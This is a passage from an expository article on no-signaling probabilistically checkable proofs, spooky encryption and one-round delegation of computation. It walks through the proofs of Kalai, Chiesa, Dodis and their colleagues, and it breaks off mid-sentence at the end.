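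1. It picks a random line, reads $X$ or one of the $P_i$ at every point on it, and checks that the answers fit a polynomial of low degree.
2. It picks a random point, reads $P_{i-1}$ and $P_i$ along the line through it in the direction of coordinate $i$, and checks the equation that connects them.
3. It picks a random point and checks that $P_0$ equals the product of $\hat\varphi$ and the three factors computed from $X$.

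The verifier repeats each test $\lambda$ times with fresh random choices, where $\lambda$ is the security parameter, and accepts only if every test passes. It reads a total of $\lambda$ times a polylogarithmic number of places in the proof.

The verifier also needs the value of $\hat\varphi$ at a few points. It can compute the part that depends on the input in time $n$ times a polylogarithmic factor. The part that describes the circuit's wiring takes very little memory to compute, but too much time for the verifier. Kalai and colleagues therefore have extra provers prove the wiring values, using an earlier no-signaling proof system for computations with little memory.

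### Conditioning on passed tests

A cheating prover may pass all these tests with only a tiny probability $p$. Its usual answers could still be random, since it only needs to give convincing ones with probability $p$. Kalai and colleagues isolate the convincing part by fixing a set of questions $q$ and a list of answers $a_q$ that pass every test, then studying the strategy conditioned on the prover having given those answers. For any further set $Q$ of places, the new distribution is $A_{q \cup Q}$ conditioned on $a_q$. The new strategy has a smaller locality, because $q$ takes up some of the $K$ places.

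To see why it also passes fresh tests, imagine drawing the tests in pairs. A coin toss decides which test of each pair goes into $q$ and which is kept as a fresh test. If at least $r$ pairs contain a failing test, the chance that $q$ avoids all the failing tests is at most $2^{-r}$. A prover will therefore rarely pass every test in $q$ and still fail more than $r$ of the fresh ones. Conditioning on an event of probability $p$ can make this rare outcome at most $1/p$ times more likely. After conditioning, at most $r$ of the $\lambda$ fresh tests of each kind fail, except with probability about

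$$\frac{2^{-r}\,\mathrm{polylog}(N)}{p}.$$

With $r$ a suitable power of $\log N$, this is far below $1/N$ even when $p$ is negligible.

The argument tolerates only very small leaks of information between the provers, because conditioning on a rare event also magnifies the leak. Kalai and colleagues have to allow for it growing by a factor exponential in the total length of the answers, so they prove soundness only against provers whose leak is at most $2^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{polylog}(T)}$. A scheme that separates provers by encryption needs encryption strong enough to keep the leak within this limit.

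Random tests also almost never touch any particular point, so the prover could lie only at the point that holds $w_4$. The analysis therefore ignores the answer there. It draws $\lambda$ random lines through the point and takes the value implied by the other answers on most of these lines. Kalai and colleagues show that values read in this way are locally consistent, meaning that each clause of the circuit, taken separately, holds except with some small probability $\eta$. This does not yet show that the output is right.

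### The induction on two gates

In the four-wire example, the clauses for the inputs imply that $w_1$ and $w_2$ are each wrong with probability at most $\eta$. If $w_3$ is wrong, then $w_1$ is wrong, or $w_2$ is wrong, or the three values break the rule for the OR gate. Hence

$$\Pr[w_3 \text{ wrong}] \le \eta + \eta + \eta = 3\eta.$$

The same reasoning applied to $w_1$, $w_3$ and $w_4$ gives

$$\Pr[w_4 \text{ wrong}] \le \eta + 3\eta + \eta = 5\eta.$$

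The second step uses a different set of wires from the first. It works because the no-signaling condition gives $w_3$ the same distribution in both sets. But the verifier also checks the clause requiring the output to be 1, so the false value $w_4 = 1$ must appear with probability at least $1-\eta$. Therefore $1 - \eta \le 5\eta$, and $\eta$ is at least 1/6. No prover can keep the failure probability of every clause below 1/6 and still claim the wrong output.

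The bound counts a possible error in $w_1$ twice, because $w_1$ affects $w_4$ both directly and through $w_3$. In a deep circuit, the number of paths from an early wire to a later one can double with every layer. The bound after $T$ layers is then about $2^T\eta$, which is useless unless $T$ is very small.

Reading more wires together avoids the double counting. If all four wires fit into one set, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most $4\eta$, because each rule counts only once. For a large circuit, two neighbouring layers are enough. Let $e_h$ be the probability that layer $h$ contains a wrong value. If layer $h$ is entirely right and all the gates between it and the next layer obey their rules, then the next layer is right too, so

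$$e_{h+1} \le e_h + S\eta.$$

Errors now add up instead of doubling, and the total after $T$ layers is about $TS\eta$, or $N\eta$. In what Kalai and colleagues call the base PCP, the parameters are chosen so that each gate adds at most $0.3/N$. The output is then right with probability at least 0.7, so a prover cannot claim a wrong output almost every time.

The bound $\eta$ must be smaller than about $1/N$, as a chain of $N$ gates that each copy the gate before shows. A prover can flip the value at one random gate and copy correctly everywhere else. Each gate then breaks its rule with probability only $1/N$, but the output is always wrong.

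The verifier never has to read two whole layers, as long as the prover would need consistent answers if it did. For example, in the four-layer circuit of OR gates that fooled a two-prover test, the provers always gave one gate in the third layer the value 0 and the other the value 1, in random order. Both gates are ORs of the same two gates below, so they should be equal, but no single gate test could detect the mismatch. If $K$ is at least 4, the prover needs a joint distribution for these two gates and their two inputs. Each OR rule holds with certainty in that distribution, so the two gates always agree, which contradicts the distribution in which they always differ.

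For the base PCP, $K$ must be at least $S$ times a polylogarithmic factor. Since $K$ becomes the number of provers, a computation that uses a lot of memory needs many provers.

### The augmented PCP

Kalai and colleagues remove the dependence on memory by changing the circuit. After each layer they insert another circuit that computes the low-degree extension of that layer over a small field. The inserted circuit then checks that the values along every line fit a low-degree polynomial. An honest computation always passes these checks, but they are included so that a few random points can stand in for the whole layer.

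Let $E_h$ be the event that the values at $\nu$ random points in the extension of layer $h$ are all correct, where $\nu$ is of order $\log T + \log S$. For any wire in the layer, consider the lines that join it to these points. Because of the inserted checks, the values along each line almost certainly fit a low-degree polynomial. If the wire's value is wrong, this polynomial differs from the correct one, and two different polynomials of such low degree agree on fewer than half of the line's other points. Each random point therefore has at least an even chance of revealing the error, so the probability that the wire is wrong and all $\nu$ points are correct is at most about $2^{-\nu}$.

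For the induction step, suppose $E_h$ happens. Each wire in layer $h$, taken singly, is then very likely to be right. One can follow the values gate by gate through the next layer and its inserted circuit. The error doubles at every level, but the inserted circuit has depth only $O(\log S)$, so the error grows by a factor of at most $2^{O(\log S)}$, which is polynomial in $S$. Random points in the next layer's extension are therefore also likely to be right, and

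$$\Pr[\text{not } E_{h+1}] \le \Pr[\text{not } E_h] + \mathrm{poly}(S)\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ now also absorbs polylogarithmic factors and the tiny error from $\nu$. The large growth happens only within a layer, after which conditioning on the new event starts the count afresh. From one layer to the next, the errors just add:

| What the induction shows to be right in each layer | Locality needed | Bound on the error after $T$ layers |
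| --- | --- | --- |
| Single wires | $\mathrm{polylog}(T)$ | about $2^T\eta$ |
| The whole layer at once | $S \cdot \mathrm{polylog}(T)$ | about $TS\eta$ |
| Random points of the layer's extension | $\mathrm{polylog}(T)$ | $T \cdot \mathrm{poly}(S)\,\eta$ |

The tests make $\eta$ smaller as the circuit gets larger. Kalai and colleagues pad the inserted circuits with dummy gates where necessary, so that $\eta$ is small enough to keep the total error in the last row below 1.

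### From a written proof to separate provers

In a no-signaling PCP, the answers depend only on which places the verifier reads. Separate provers have more freedom, because two of them could answer the same question differently. To deal with this, the multi-prover verifier uses $K$ provers, more than the number of places it reads, and sends each of its questions to a different prover chosen at random. Every other prover gets a fixed dummy question, whose answer the verifier ignores.

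If dishonest provers could fool this verifier, one could turn their strategy into a dishonest PCP. To answer a set $Q$, one would assign its places to provers at random, take their answers, and average over the assignments. The averaged answers don't depend on which prover received which question, remain no-signaling, and are accepted just as often. Since the PCP is sound, the provers can't fool the verifier.

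For a computation of $T$ steps and any $\lambda$ above some fixed power of $\log T$, this gives a proof with $\lambda \cdot \mathrm{polylog}(T)$ provers that accepts a false statement with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$. The verifier runs in time $(n + \lambda^2)\,\mathrm{polylog}(T)$. For problems solvable in polynomial time, about $\sqrt n$ provers reduce the error to $2^{-\sqrt n}$, and the verifier still runs in nearly linear time.

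### Why the computation must be deterministic

The induction compares each answer with the correct value from the circuit's real computation, in which the input determines every wire. This gives the induction a fixed reference even though no-signaling provers may have no fixed proof.

This is no longer true if the circuit also takes a witness, an unknown solution that the prover must supply. For example, the circuit's inputs might be colours for the corners of a graph, and its gates might check the edges. No clause fixes the colour of any corner, so there is no correct value to start from. Local checks can't supply one, because a large graph has far more corners than $K$, and every set of $K$ corners may have a proper colouring even though the whole graph has none.

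No construction of this kind can avoid the obstacle for every problem in NEXP unless EXP equals NEXP, so proving statements that need a witness requires other methods.

### Linearity testing and negative probabilities

Chiesa, Manohar and Shinkar, in *Probabilistic Checking against Non-Signaling Strategies from Linearity Testing*, prove that an existing PCP resists no-signaling provers without modification. Arora and colleagues had published it in 1998 as a step towards the PCP theorem. Its verifier reads only 11 bits, but the proof is exponentially long.

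In place of a low-degree extension, this proof uses XORs. It lists the XOR of every subset of the wires, and more generally of every collection of products $w_iw_j$. For a circuit with $N$ wires, there are $2^{N^2}$ entries. An honest proof is a linear function, meaning that $f(x) + f(y) = f(x+y)$ for all $x$ and $y$, where addition is XOR. The linearity test checks this equation for random $x$ and $y$, which takes three bits. The verifier then makes two more checks:

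- It takes the XOR of a random subset of the circuit's equations and checks that the encoded values satisfy the result. This takes one bit.
- It multiplies the XORs of two random subsets of wires and compares the result with the entry that should hold their product. This takes three bits.

To guard against an error at any particular entry, the verifier picks a random $z$ and computes $f(x+z) + f(z)$ instead of reading $f(x)$ directly, so each of these four bits takes two queries. The linearity test takes three more, for a total of $3 + 2 \cdot 4 = 11$.

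A fixed string that passes the linearity test with high probability agrees with some linear function almost everywhere. It is less obvious what a no-signaling prover that passes the test must be close to. Chiesa and colleagues use the fact that every no-signaling strategy for a written proof is equivalent to a quasi-distribution over fixed proofs. A quasi-distribution assigns each proof a weight. The weights sum to 1, but some may be negative.

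The strategy that always gives the corners of a triangle different colours in pairs is an example. Six of the eight colourings with red and blue use both colours, and two use only one. Give each of the six the weight $1/4$ and each of the two the weight $-1/4$. The weights sum to 1. Two colourings make both A and B red, and their weights cancel:

$$\Pr[\text{A and B red}] = -\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 0, \qquad \Pr[\text{A red, B blue}] = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12.$$

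Any two corners therefore have ordinary joint probabilities and always get different colours. Negative probabilities appear only in the joint distribution over all three corners, and a prover with $K = 2$ never has to answer for all three at once.

A no-signaling proof is linear if it corresponds to a quasi-distribution over linear functions. The same researchers had shown earlier that a strategy that fails the linearity test with probability at most $\varepsilon$ is close, once corrected, to a linear no-signaling strategy. Their bound on the distance was $2^{O(K)}\varepsilon$, which is too weak when $K$ grows with the circuit. They improved it to $O(|Q|\sqrt\varepsilon)$ for a set $Q$ of questions, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small and the original locality is roughly the square of the new one. The distance is then a small constant for the four bits that matter here.

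### A shorter induction

Linearity makes the layer-by-layer argument much simpler. Let $E_h$ now be the event that $t$ random XORs of the wires in layer $h$ are right. Suppose one wire in the layer is wrong. The possible XORs form pairs that differ only in whether they include this wire, and exactly one XOR in each pair is wrong. A random XOR is therefore right with probability 1/2, and all $t$ are right with probability $2^{-t}$. So if $E_h$ happens, any particular wire is very likely to be right, and the induction can continue to the next layer.

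Extra circuits are unnecessary because the proof already contains every XOR. A locality of $O(\log N)$ is enough for linear proofs, and allowing arbitrary proofs roughly squares it to $O(\log^2 N)$. The verifier reads only a constant number of bits, but it still needs about $\log^2 N$ provers and ignores most of their answers.

As before, the induction needs each rule to fail with probability below about $1/N$, but a verifier that reads 11 bits once can detect only much larger errors. Chiesa and colleagues reach the smaller error by conditioning on the prover passing many repetitions of the test. These repetitions appear only in the analysis, so the real verifier doesn't have to perform them. The analysis guarantees only that one run of the 11-bit test catches a false proof with probability at least 1 in 100,000. But there are already enough provers for the verifier to run the test about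 $\log^2 N$ times, which reduces the error to $2^{-O(\log^2 N)}$.

The proof is impractical for delegation because each question is $N^2$ bits long, and the verifier could do the computation itself in the time it takes to write one down. To keep the result meaningful, Chiesa and colleagues require the verifier to choose its questions knowing only the length of the input. Once it has the input, it can decide whether to accept in time $O(n)$.

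### Is there a no-signaling PCP theorem?

The ordinary PCP theorem combines a proof of polynomial length with a constant number of places to read. A no-signaling version would do the same for deterministic computations, and would also need only constant locality. In 2020, researchers did not know whether such a theorem was true:

| | Places read | Locality | Proof length | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
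| Kalai and colleagues | $\mathrm{polylog}(T)$ | $\mathrm{polylog}(T)$ | polynomial | proved |
| Chiesa and colleagues | 11 | $O(\log^2 N)$ | exponential | proved |
| Jahanara and colleagues | constant, with $\mathrm{polylog}(T)$ bits in each | constant | exponential | depends on an unproved hypothesis |
| No-signaling PCP theorem | constant | constant | polynomial | open in 2020 |

Locality is the main obstacle, because the induction needs about $\log N$ random XORs in each layer to keep the error small over the whole circuit, and it has no obvious replacement that uses only a constant number. Chiesa and colleagues also point out that two no-signaling provers can't prove anything beyond PSPACE, which may be a sign that constant locality can't be achieved.

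Jahanara and colleagues try to get around the obstacle by storing a list of answers to many questions at each position in the proof, so a prover who has to be consistent on only a few positions must still be consistent on many bits. The verifier checks that the lists are linear and that they agree with each other. Together, these checks show only that the prover is close to a strategy that carries almost no signal. The argument needs a strategy that carries none, so they assume that one exists nearby with only slightly lower locality. In terms of linear programs, the assumption is that any solution that nearly satisfies the Sherali–Adams constraints is close to one that satisfies them exactly.

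Even if the hypothesis holds, the proof would be exponentially long. Researchers use composition to shorten ordinary PCPs and reduce the number of bits the verifier reads. In composition, a second, smaller PCP checks the verifier's decision in the first. Jahanara and colleagues expect a no-signaling version of composition to be an important step towards the full theorem.

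## Why did encrypting the questions to a single prover fail as a general method?

Cryptographers turned to proofs that resist no-signaling provers after a simpler plan failed as a general method. The plan was to take any multi-prover proof, sound only against local provers, and have one machine play all the provers, using encryption instead of physical separation to isolate them. Biehl, Meyer and Wetzel proposed one version in 1998, and Aiello, Bhatt, Ostrovsky and Rajagopalan proposed another in 2000. If the plan had worked, it would have given short two-message arguments for every problem in NP. The client would send one message, the server would reply with one, and the client could check that a solution exists without reading it.

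### One machine, several keys

Dodis, Halevi and colleagues (2016), in *Spooky Encryption and its Applications*, set out the protocol for a proof with $k$ provers:

1. The verifier draws the questions $q_1, \dots, q_k$ as it would for separate provers.
2. For each $i$, it generates a fresh pair of keys for fully homomorphic encryption, a public key $pk_i$ and a secret key $sk_i$, and encrypts $q_i$ under $pk_i$ to get a ciphertext $c_i$.
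3. It sends all the public keys and ciphertexts to the machine in one message.
4. For each $i$, the machine runs the $i$-th honest prover's program on $c_i$ under encryption. It returns the resulting ciphertexts $c'_1, \dots, c'_k$.
5. The verifier decrypts each $c'_i$ with $sk_i$ to get an answer $a_i$, and accepts if the original verifier would accept these questions and answers.

The two sides exchange $k$ public keys, $k$ encrypted questions and $k$ encrypted answers. Two provers are enough for any problem in NP, and the total length is then polynomial in the security parameter and only polylogarithmic in the length of the statement and its solution. Private information retrieval also works. The machine writes each prover's answers to every possible question into a database, and the verifier retrieves one entry from each database.

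Aiello and his co-authors applied the method to a PCP, with a separate encrypted query for each place the verifier wanted to read. The triangle with two colours shows why this version fails. Suppose the verifier asks for the colours at both ends of a random edge. The machine can answer red to the first query and blue to the second, whatever they are, and pass every time, because nothing makes it answer both from the same written proof. In an unpublished manuscript, *Succinct Proofs for NP and Spooky Interactions* (2004), Dwork, Langberg, Naor, Nissim and Reingold pointed out that PCPs are not enough. Aiello and his co-authors withdrew their paper before the conference, although it still appeared in the proceedings. A multi-prover proof has cross-checks against this kind of inconsistency, so Dwork and her co-authors asked whether the method would work with one.

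### Where the soundness argument breaks

The argument for soundness was that when the machine prepares its answer to $q_1$, it has the other questions only as ciphertexts under keys it lacks, and it cannot distinguish these from encryptions of zeros. Its answer would therefore depend only on $q_1$ and its own coin tosses. The same would be true of every other answer, so the machine's strategy would be local, and the soundness of the multi-prover proof would limit its chance of success.

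The argument is right that no answer reveals another question. If the distribution of $a_1$ changed detectably with $q_2$, someone who had generated only the first pair of keys could decrypt $a_1$ and learn something about $q_2$. The same attack would work on any group of answers whose joint distribution changed detectably with a question outside the group. Secure encryption rules out these attacks, so the machine's answers are computationally no-signaling.

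The answers need not be local. They are local if some functions $a_i(q_i, r)$, all using the same random string $r$, produce their joint distribution. To notice that no such functions exist, an observer may have to decrypt every answer and compare it with every question. But an observer who holds all the keys has no encryption left to break, so a failure of locality need not lead to an attack on the encryption. The machine can use $c_2$ when it computes $c'_1$, provided that the effect on $a_1$ looks random to anyone without $sk_2$.

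*Succinct Proofs for NP and Spooky Interactions* (2004) called this kind of coordination spooky, after Einstein's phrase for entanglement, "spooky action at a distance". It proved that secure encryption limits the machine to strategies that are no-signaling up to a negligible error, and that homomorphic encryption lets it carry out any efficient local strategy. It remained unclear whether the machine could use strategies between these two limits. According to Bitansky and Chiesa, in *Succinct Arguments from Multi-prover Interactive Proofs and Their Efficiency Benefits*, the 2004 researchers could not prove that any retrieval scheme was immune to spooky interactions, or find one that was vulnerable. Dwork, Naor and Rothblum (2016), in *Spooky Interaction and its Discontents*, add that the earlier work had counterexamples to ways of proving the method sound but did not directly refute the method.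 It therefore remained what Kalai calls a heuristic for more than a decade.

### A Popescu–Rohrlich box under encryption

Dodis and colleagues settled the question by constructing secure encryption schemes that allow spooky interactions. Suppose someone has an encryption of $x$ under one key and an encryption of $y$ under another, but neither secret key. With a spooky scheme, they can choose any efficiently computable function $f$ and produce two new ciphertexts, one under each key, which decrypt to bits $a$ and $b$ with

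$$a \oplus b = f(x,y).$$

Each bit alone is a fair coin flip, so neither reveals anything about $x$ or $y$.

In the CHSH game, the machine uses AND as the function. The verifier encrypts its random bits $x$ and $y$ under separate keys, and the answers it decrypts satisfy $a \oplus b = x \wedge y$. Each answer alone is a fair coin flip, so the answers have the same distribution as those of a Popescu–Rohrlich box. The machine therefore always wins, apart from a small error in some schemes. Neither local nor entangled provers can do this. The machine is an ordinary computer with no entanglement, and it never learns the questions or its own answers. No physical law prevents this, because both ciphertexts are in the same place.

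One of the two constructions uses obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that people can run it without learning what is inside. The public key $pk_1$ comes with a scrambled program that contains the secret key $sk_1$. Given the ciphertexts of $x$ and $y$, the program

1. picks a random bit $a$ and encrypts it under $pk_1$;
2. decrypts the first ciphertext to get $x$;
3. computes $a \oplus (x \wedge y)$ under encryption from the second ciphertext, which gives an encryption of $b$ under $pk_2$.

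The scrambled program outputs only the two new ciphertexts. Two provers can imitate the box in the same way by sending one bit, but here that bit never leaves the program. The encryption under $pk_2$ must also hide which computation produced $c'_2$, or that ciphertext could leak $x$.

The other construction needs only the learning with errors (LWE) assumption, which also underlies standard homomorphic encryption. It holds that linear equations modulo a large number $q$ become hard to solve once someone adds small random errors to them. The construction starts from an existing scheme that can compute on ciphertexts under two different keys. Decrypting the result takes both secret keys. Each key gives a number, $v_1$ or $v_2$, and

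$$v_1 + v_2 = \frac{q}{2}\, f(x,y) + e \pmod q,$$

where the error $e$ is small. The usual procedure adds the numbers and then rounds to 0 or $q/2$, which stand for the bits 0 and 1. Dodis and colleagues noticed that one can round each number first and XOR the two bits afterwards, almost always with the same result.

For example, let $q = 1000$, $f(x,y) = 1$ and $e = 3$, so that the two numbers sum to 503. If they are 130 and 373, they round to 0 and 500, and the bits 0 and 1 have the correct XOR. If they are 251 and 252, both round to 500, and the XOR is wrong. This happens only when the numbers are very close to the midpoints 250 or 750. The machine adds a random shift to $v_1$ and subtracts it from $v_2$, which makes $v_1$ equally likely to be any number modulo $q$. The probability of a mistake is then at most $2(|e|+1)/q$, or 0.8 percent here.

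Since each key now decrypts its own ciphertext to its own bit, the scheme is spooky. Unlike the obfuscation scheme, it requires all the keys to use a common random string, and it needs a stronger form of the LWE assumption to make the error negligible. But the obfuscation scheme depends on much stronger assumptions, including obfuscation that resists exponentially powerful attacks.

Dodis and colleagues also extend spooky evaluation from two keys to any number $n$. They process the circuit for $f$ gate by gate and represent the value on each wire as the XOR of $n$ encrypted bits, one under each key. For an XOR gate, the machine combines the bits under each key separately. For an AND gate, it uses

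$$\Big(\bigoplus_i u_i\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigoplus_j v_j\Big) = \bigoplus_{i,j} (u_i \wedge v_j),$$

and computes each term with the two-key method. In the end, the $n$ answers have $f$ of all the questions as their XOR, while any $n-1$ of them look like independent coin flips.

### A sound proof that becomes unsound

The CHSH game does not prove any statement, and honest provers cannot always win it. To refute the method, Dodis and colleagues needed a proof system that is complete and sound with separate provers. They used a three-colouring test suggested in the 2004 manuscript. The test relies on Erez Petrank's 1994 theorem that, for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-complete to distinguish graphs that can be properly coloured with three colours from graphs in which every assignment of three colours gives the same colour to both ends of at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the edges.

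The verifier picks a random edge with vertices $u$ and $v$. It sends the two provers $(u,v)$, $(u,u)$ or $(v,v)$, each with probability 1/3. The provers must give the same colour if they received the same vertex, and different colours otherwise.

Local provers fail on a badly colourable graph with probability at least $\varepsilon/6$. Shared randomness doesn't help them, so we can treat their strategies as two fixed colourings. Suppose they fail with probability less than $\varepsilon/6$. If the colourings differ at one or both ends of an edge, the provers fail the tests that repeat a corner of that edge with probability at least 1/3. The colourings therefore differ on less than a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the edges. But the first colouring gives both ends the same colour on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the edges. The colourings must agree on more than $\varepsilon/2$ of the edges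 where this happens, so the first prover's colour for $u$ matches the second prover's colour for $v$ there. The provers fail the test $(u,v)$ on these edges, which is enough to bring their failure probability above $\varepsilon/6$ and contradict the assumption.

A single machine that receives the questions under spooky encryption can ignore the graph and use only two of the three colours. It chooses the function that is 0 when the two questions are equal and 1 when they differ, and uses the resulting bits as colours. The colours match exactly when the corners do, so the verifier accepts on every graph, apart from any error in the spooky evaluation. Repeating the game with more provers can bring the error for local provers below 1/2, but the machine can attack each copy separately and still pass.

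If the LWE assumption holds, a sound multi-prover proof and a secure homomorphic encryption scheme can therefore combine into a protocol that accepts false statements, so the general method is unsound. Some combinations might still be sound, because Dodis and colleagues built their scheme to allow the attack and other schemes might not allow it. Another option is to use any secure scheme with a stronger proof, as Kalai and colleagues did with proofs that are sound against no-signaling provers.

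Spooky encryption also has constructive uses. Several parties can each broadcast an encryption of their private input, evaluate a function of all the inputs on the ciphertexts, and decrypt one share of the result. They then need only one more round to combine the shares.

### Spooky-free encryption

To save the original method for all multi-prover proofs, the encryption itself would have to rule out spooky interactions. Dodis and colleagues define such encryption by comparing two experiments. In the real one, messages $m_1, \dots, m_n$ are under independent keys, an adversary turns the $n$ ciphertexts into new ones, and these decrypt to $m'_1, \dots, m'_n$. In the simulated one, an algorithm $S$ has to produce each new message from the corresponding old one and a shared random string $r$:

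$$m'_i = S(i, m_i; r).$$

The scheme is spooky-free if for every efficient adversary there is an efficient $S$ such that no efficient test can distinguish the two experiments. The test is given all the old and new messages together, as the failed soundness argument required. In the protocol, the old messages are the questions and the new ones are the answers. If a cheating machine convinced the verifier, the simulated answers would convince it almost as often. But the simulated answers are local, so the soundness of the multi-prover proof rules this out.

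Spooky-free encryption is easy to build if it does not have to be homomorphic, because non-malleable encryption is enough. Non-malleable encryption prevents anyone from turning a ciphertext into a different one with a related message, and it can be built from any secure public-key encryption. But an honest prover could not compute on questions encrypted this way. The protocol needs encryption that lets the prover compute freely on each ciphertext but not coordinate the results across ciphertexts.

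Dodis and colleagues achieve this by attaching a proof to each ciphertext. A fresh ciphertext comes with a zero-knowledge proof that its creator knows the message inside. A ciphertext that the machine computes comes with a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge (SNARK), a short proof that the machine obtained it from a valid ciphertext under the same key. Decryption rejects any ciphertext without a valid proof. But a SNARK for NP is already a short argument for NP, so this construction offers nothing new for delegation. SNARKs also depend on unusually strong assumptions, such as that anyone who can compute a certain value must also know a related secret.

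In 2016, Dodis and colleagues left open whether more standard assumptions would be enough. Researchers have since shown that the usual kind of security proof cannot establish this property for encryption compact enough to be useful here. Other approaches have achieved part of the original goal. In *SNARGs under LWE via Propositional Proofs*, Jin, Kalai and colleagues (2024) give short arguments for NP problems in which every false statement can be proved false in propositional logic.

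### Applying the method to a conversation with one prover

In 2009, Kalai and Ran Raz published a similar method that shortens an interactive proof to two messages when the verifier's messages are only random coin tosses. The verifier draws the coins for all $k$ rounds in advance. For round $i$, it encrypts the coins of rounds 1 to $i$ under a fresh key, and the machine computes its answer for that round under encryption. With one-bit messages, the verifier encrypts about $k^2/2$ bits. If $\gamma$ is the maximum length of a key or ciphertext, the total communication is $O(k^2\gamma)$. When each honest answer depends on only a logarithmic number of recent coins, private information retrieval reduces the communication to $k$ queries and $k$ responses.

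Dwork and colleagues showed that this method can also fail. Their counterexample is a conversation in which the verifier should always reject:

1. The prover commits to an $n$-bit string by sending a public key and an encryption of the string under that key.
2. The verifier sends a random $n$-bit string.
3. The prover opens its commitment by revealing its string and the randomness it used in the encryption.
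4. The verifier accepts if the opening is valid and the two strings are equal.

If each ciphertext has only one valid opening, the prover wins with probability $2^{-n}$, because it must commit before it sees the verifier's string. In the two-message version, the verifier's string arrives at the start as a ciphertext, and the prover can present this ciphertext and its public key as its own commitment. To open the commitment, the prover needs an encryption of the string and of the randomness used to create the ciphertext. A homomorphic scheme can include an encryption of each ciphertext's randomness in the ciphertext itself without becoming less secure. With such a scheme, the prover can send the verifier's ciphertext back as the opening, and the verifier always accepts.

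A variant of the attack works on every homomorphic scheme known in 2016 without modification. In this variant, the prover opens its commitment by revealing a secret key, and the public keys of those schemes already included an encryption of the secret key.

The machine's first answer in this attack contains an encryption of the verifier's later message, so the strategy is only computationally no-signaling. Kalai and Raz had avoided the problem by choosing longer keys for longer conversations and assuming that the encryption is secure even against attacks that take much more than polynomial time. Their security proof turns a cheating machine into an attack on the encryption, and this attack has to compute the best way to continue a half-finished conversation, which can take exponential time.

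Dwork and colleagues found that ordinary security is enough when the best continuation is easy to compute, as it is if the verifier uses only public coins and a logarithmic amount of memory. Such a verifier has only polynomially many possible states. Let $A(i,s)$ be the highest probability of acceptance from state $s$ after round $i$, and let $s_{\alpha\beta}$ be the next state after coin $\alpha$ and answer $\beta$. One can start from the final states and work backwards:

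$$A(i,s) = \tfrac12 \max_{\beta} A(i+1, s_{0\beta}) + \tfrac12 \max_{\beta} A(i+1, s_{1\beta}).$$

The method then multiplies the error by at most the number of bits in the original conversation and adds a negligible amount. This bound does not cover the commitment protocol, because its verifier must store a public key, a ciphertext and an $n$-bit string.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's proofs for computations that parallelise well have a verifier suited to this method. Combining the two gives short two-message arguments for NC, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can solve. Dwork and colleagues describe these as the first nontrivial arguments of this kind to rely only on a standard assumption about polynomial-time attacks. The arguments can be used to prove that a search was unsuccessful. For example, a member of a Bitcoin mining pool could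 prove that it had tried every number in its range and found no valid block, with an argument whose length is polylogarithmic in the size of the range.

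## How does a no-signaling proof become a one-round delegation scheme?

Encrypting the questions keeps a single machine from signaling between its answers, but doesn't make the answers local. In 2013, Kalai and colleagues proved that this restriction is enough for delegation if the underlying multi-prover proof is sound against statistically no-signaling provers. A machine that convinces the client of a false statement would then have to break the encryption. Kalai and colleagues describe the theorem as mainly a conceptual contribution, and its proof is short. The theorem lets anyone who finds a better no-signaling proof turn it into a better delegation scheme without new cryptography.

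### From a cheating machine to an attack on the encryption

Take a false statement and a proof system with $k$ provers in which $\delta$-no-signaling provers can get this statement accepted with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose a machine does better than $\varepsilon$ in the encrypted version. The argument has four steps:

1. For any list of questions $q$, generate fresh keys, encrypt each question under its own key, run the machine on the ciphertexts and decrypt its answers. This gives a distribution of answers $A_q$ for every $q$. When the verifier draws $q$, the procedure is the same as the real protocol, so these answers also convince the verifier with probability above $\varepsilon$.
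2. The proof is sound against $\delta$-no-signaling provers, so the distributions $A_q$ cannot be $\delta$-no-signaling. There must be a group $G$, two lists $q$ and $q'$ that agree on $G$, and a set $E$ of possible answers such that the probability of $a_G \in E$ differs by more than $\delta$ between the two lists.
3. Turn $q$ into $q'$ by changing one question at a time. This takes at most $k$ changes, all outside $G$, so one of them shifts the probability by more than $\delta/k$. Let $j$ be the position of that question.
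4. An attacker receives the public key $pk_j$ and an encryption of either the old or the new question at position $j$. The attacker generates all the other keys, encrypts the other questions, runs the machine, decrypts the answers of $G$ and checks whether they lie in $E$. This never requires the secret key $sk_j$, because $j$ is outside $G$. The result shows, with an advantage of more than $\delta/k$, which question the ciphertext contains.

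For example, suppose there are three one-bit questions, and the machine's first answer is 0 with probability 0.50 on the list $(0,0,0)$ and 0.56 on $(0,1,1)$. If the probability on $(0,1,0)$ is 0.54, changing the second question accounts for 0.04 of the 0.06 difference. An attacker trying to tell whether a ciphertext contains 0 or 1 puts it in the second position, encrypts 0 for the other two, and decrypts the first answer. That answer is 0 with probability 0.50 if the ciphertext contains 0 and 0.54 if it contains 1, which is impossible if the encryption is secure.

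The first step also runs the machine on question lists that the verifier never sends. Provers who abort only on the unused list $(1,1,1)$ can always win the anti-correlation game, but a machine can't copy them because it would have to recognise that list from its ciphertexts.

The theorem also covers Kalai and Raz's method for shortening a conversation to two messages. The method in effect uses one prover for each round, and the resulting multi-prover proof is sound against statistically no-signaling provers. Kalai and colleagues think the original argument was complicated because it lacked the right terminology.

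### Why ordinary encryption security was not enough

Encryption normally has to resist only attackers who run in polynomial time. The attack above can take much longer, because $E$ may be any set of answers. If the answers of $G$ have $\ell$ bits in total, there may be no faster way to recognise the members of $E$ than to look them up in a table with $2^\ell$ entries. The table has about a billion entries for 30 bits and about $10^{90}$ for 300 bits.

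A machine could use a strategy that is computationally but not statistically no-signaling, such as answering with an encryption of another prover's question. Soundness against statistically no-signaling provers does not cover such a strategy.

The encryption must also keep the leak within the exponentially small $\delta$ that the proof system tolerates, even against an attacker who runs for about $2^\ell$ steps.

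Longer keys can provide this protection if the encryption is sub-exponentially secure, meaning that for some constant $c > 0$, keys of length $\kappa$ withstand every attack of up to $2^{\kappa^c}$ steps. The client then needs keys slightly longer than $\ell^{1/c}$. If $c = 1/2$ and the attack takes $2^{1000}$ steps, the keys need about a million bits. The key length is still polynomial in $\ell$, so the client's work stays polynomial too.

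The 2013 paper assumes sub-exponential security, whereas Kalai's survey requires only security against quasi-polynomial attacks, which take up to $2^{\mathrm{polylog}(\kappa)}$ steps. The two assumptions support different guarantees:

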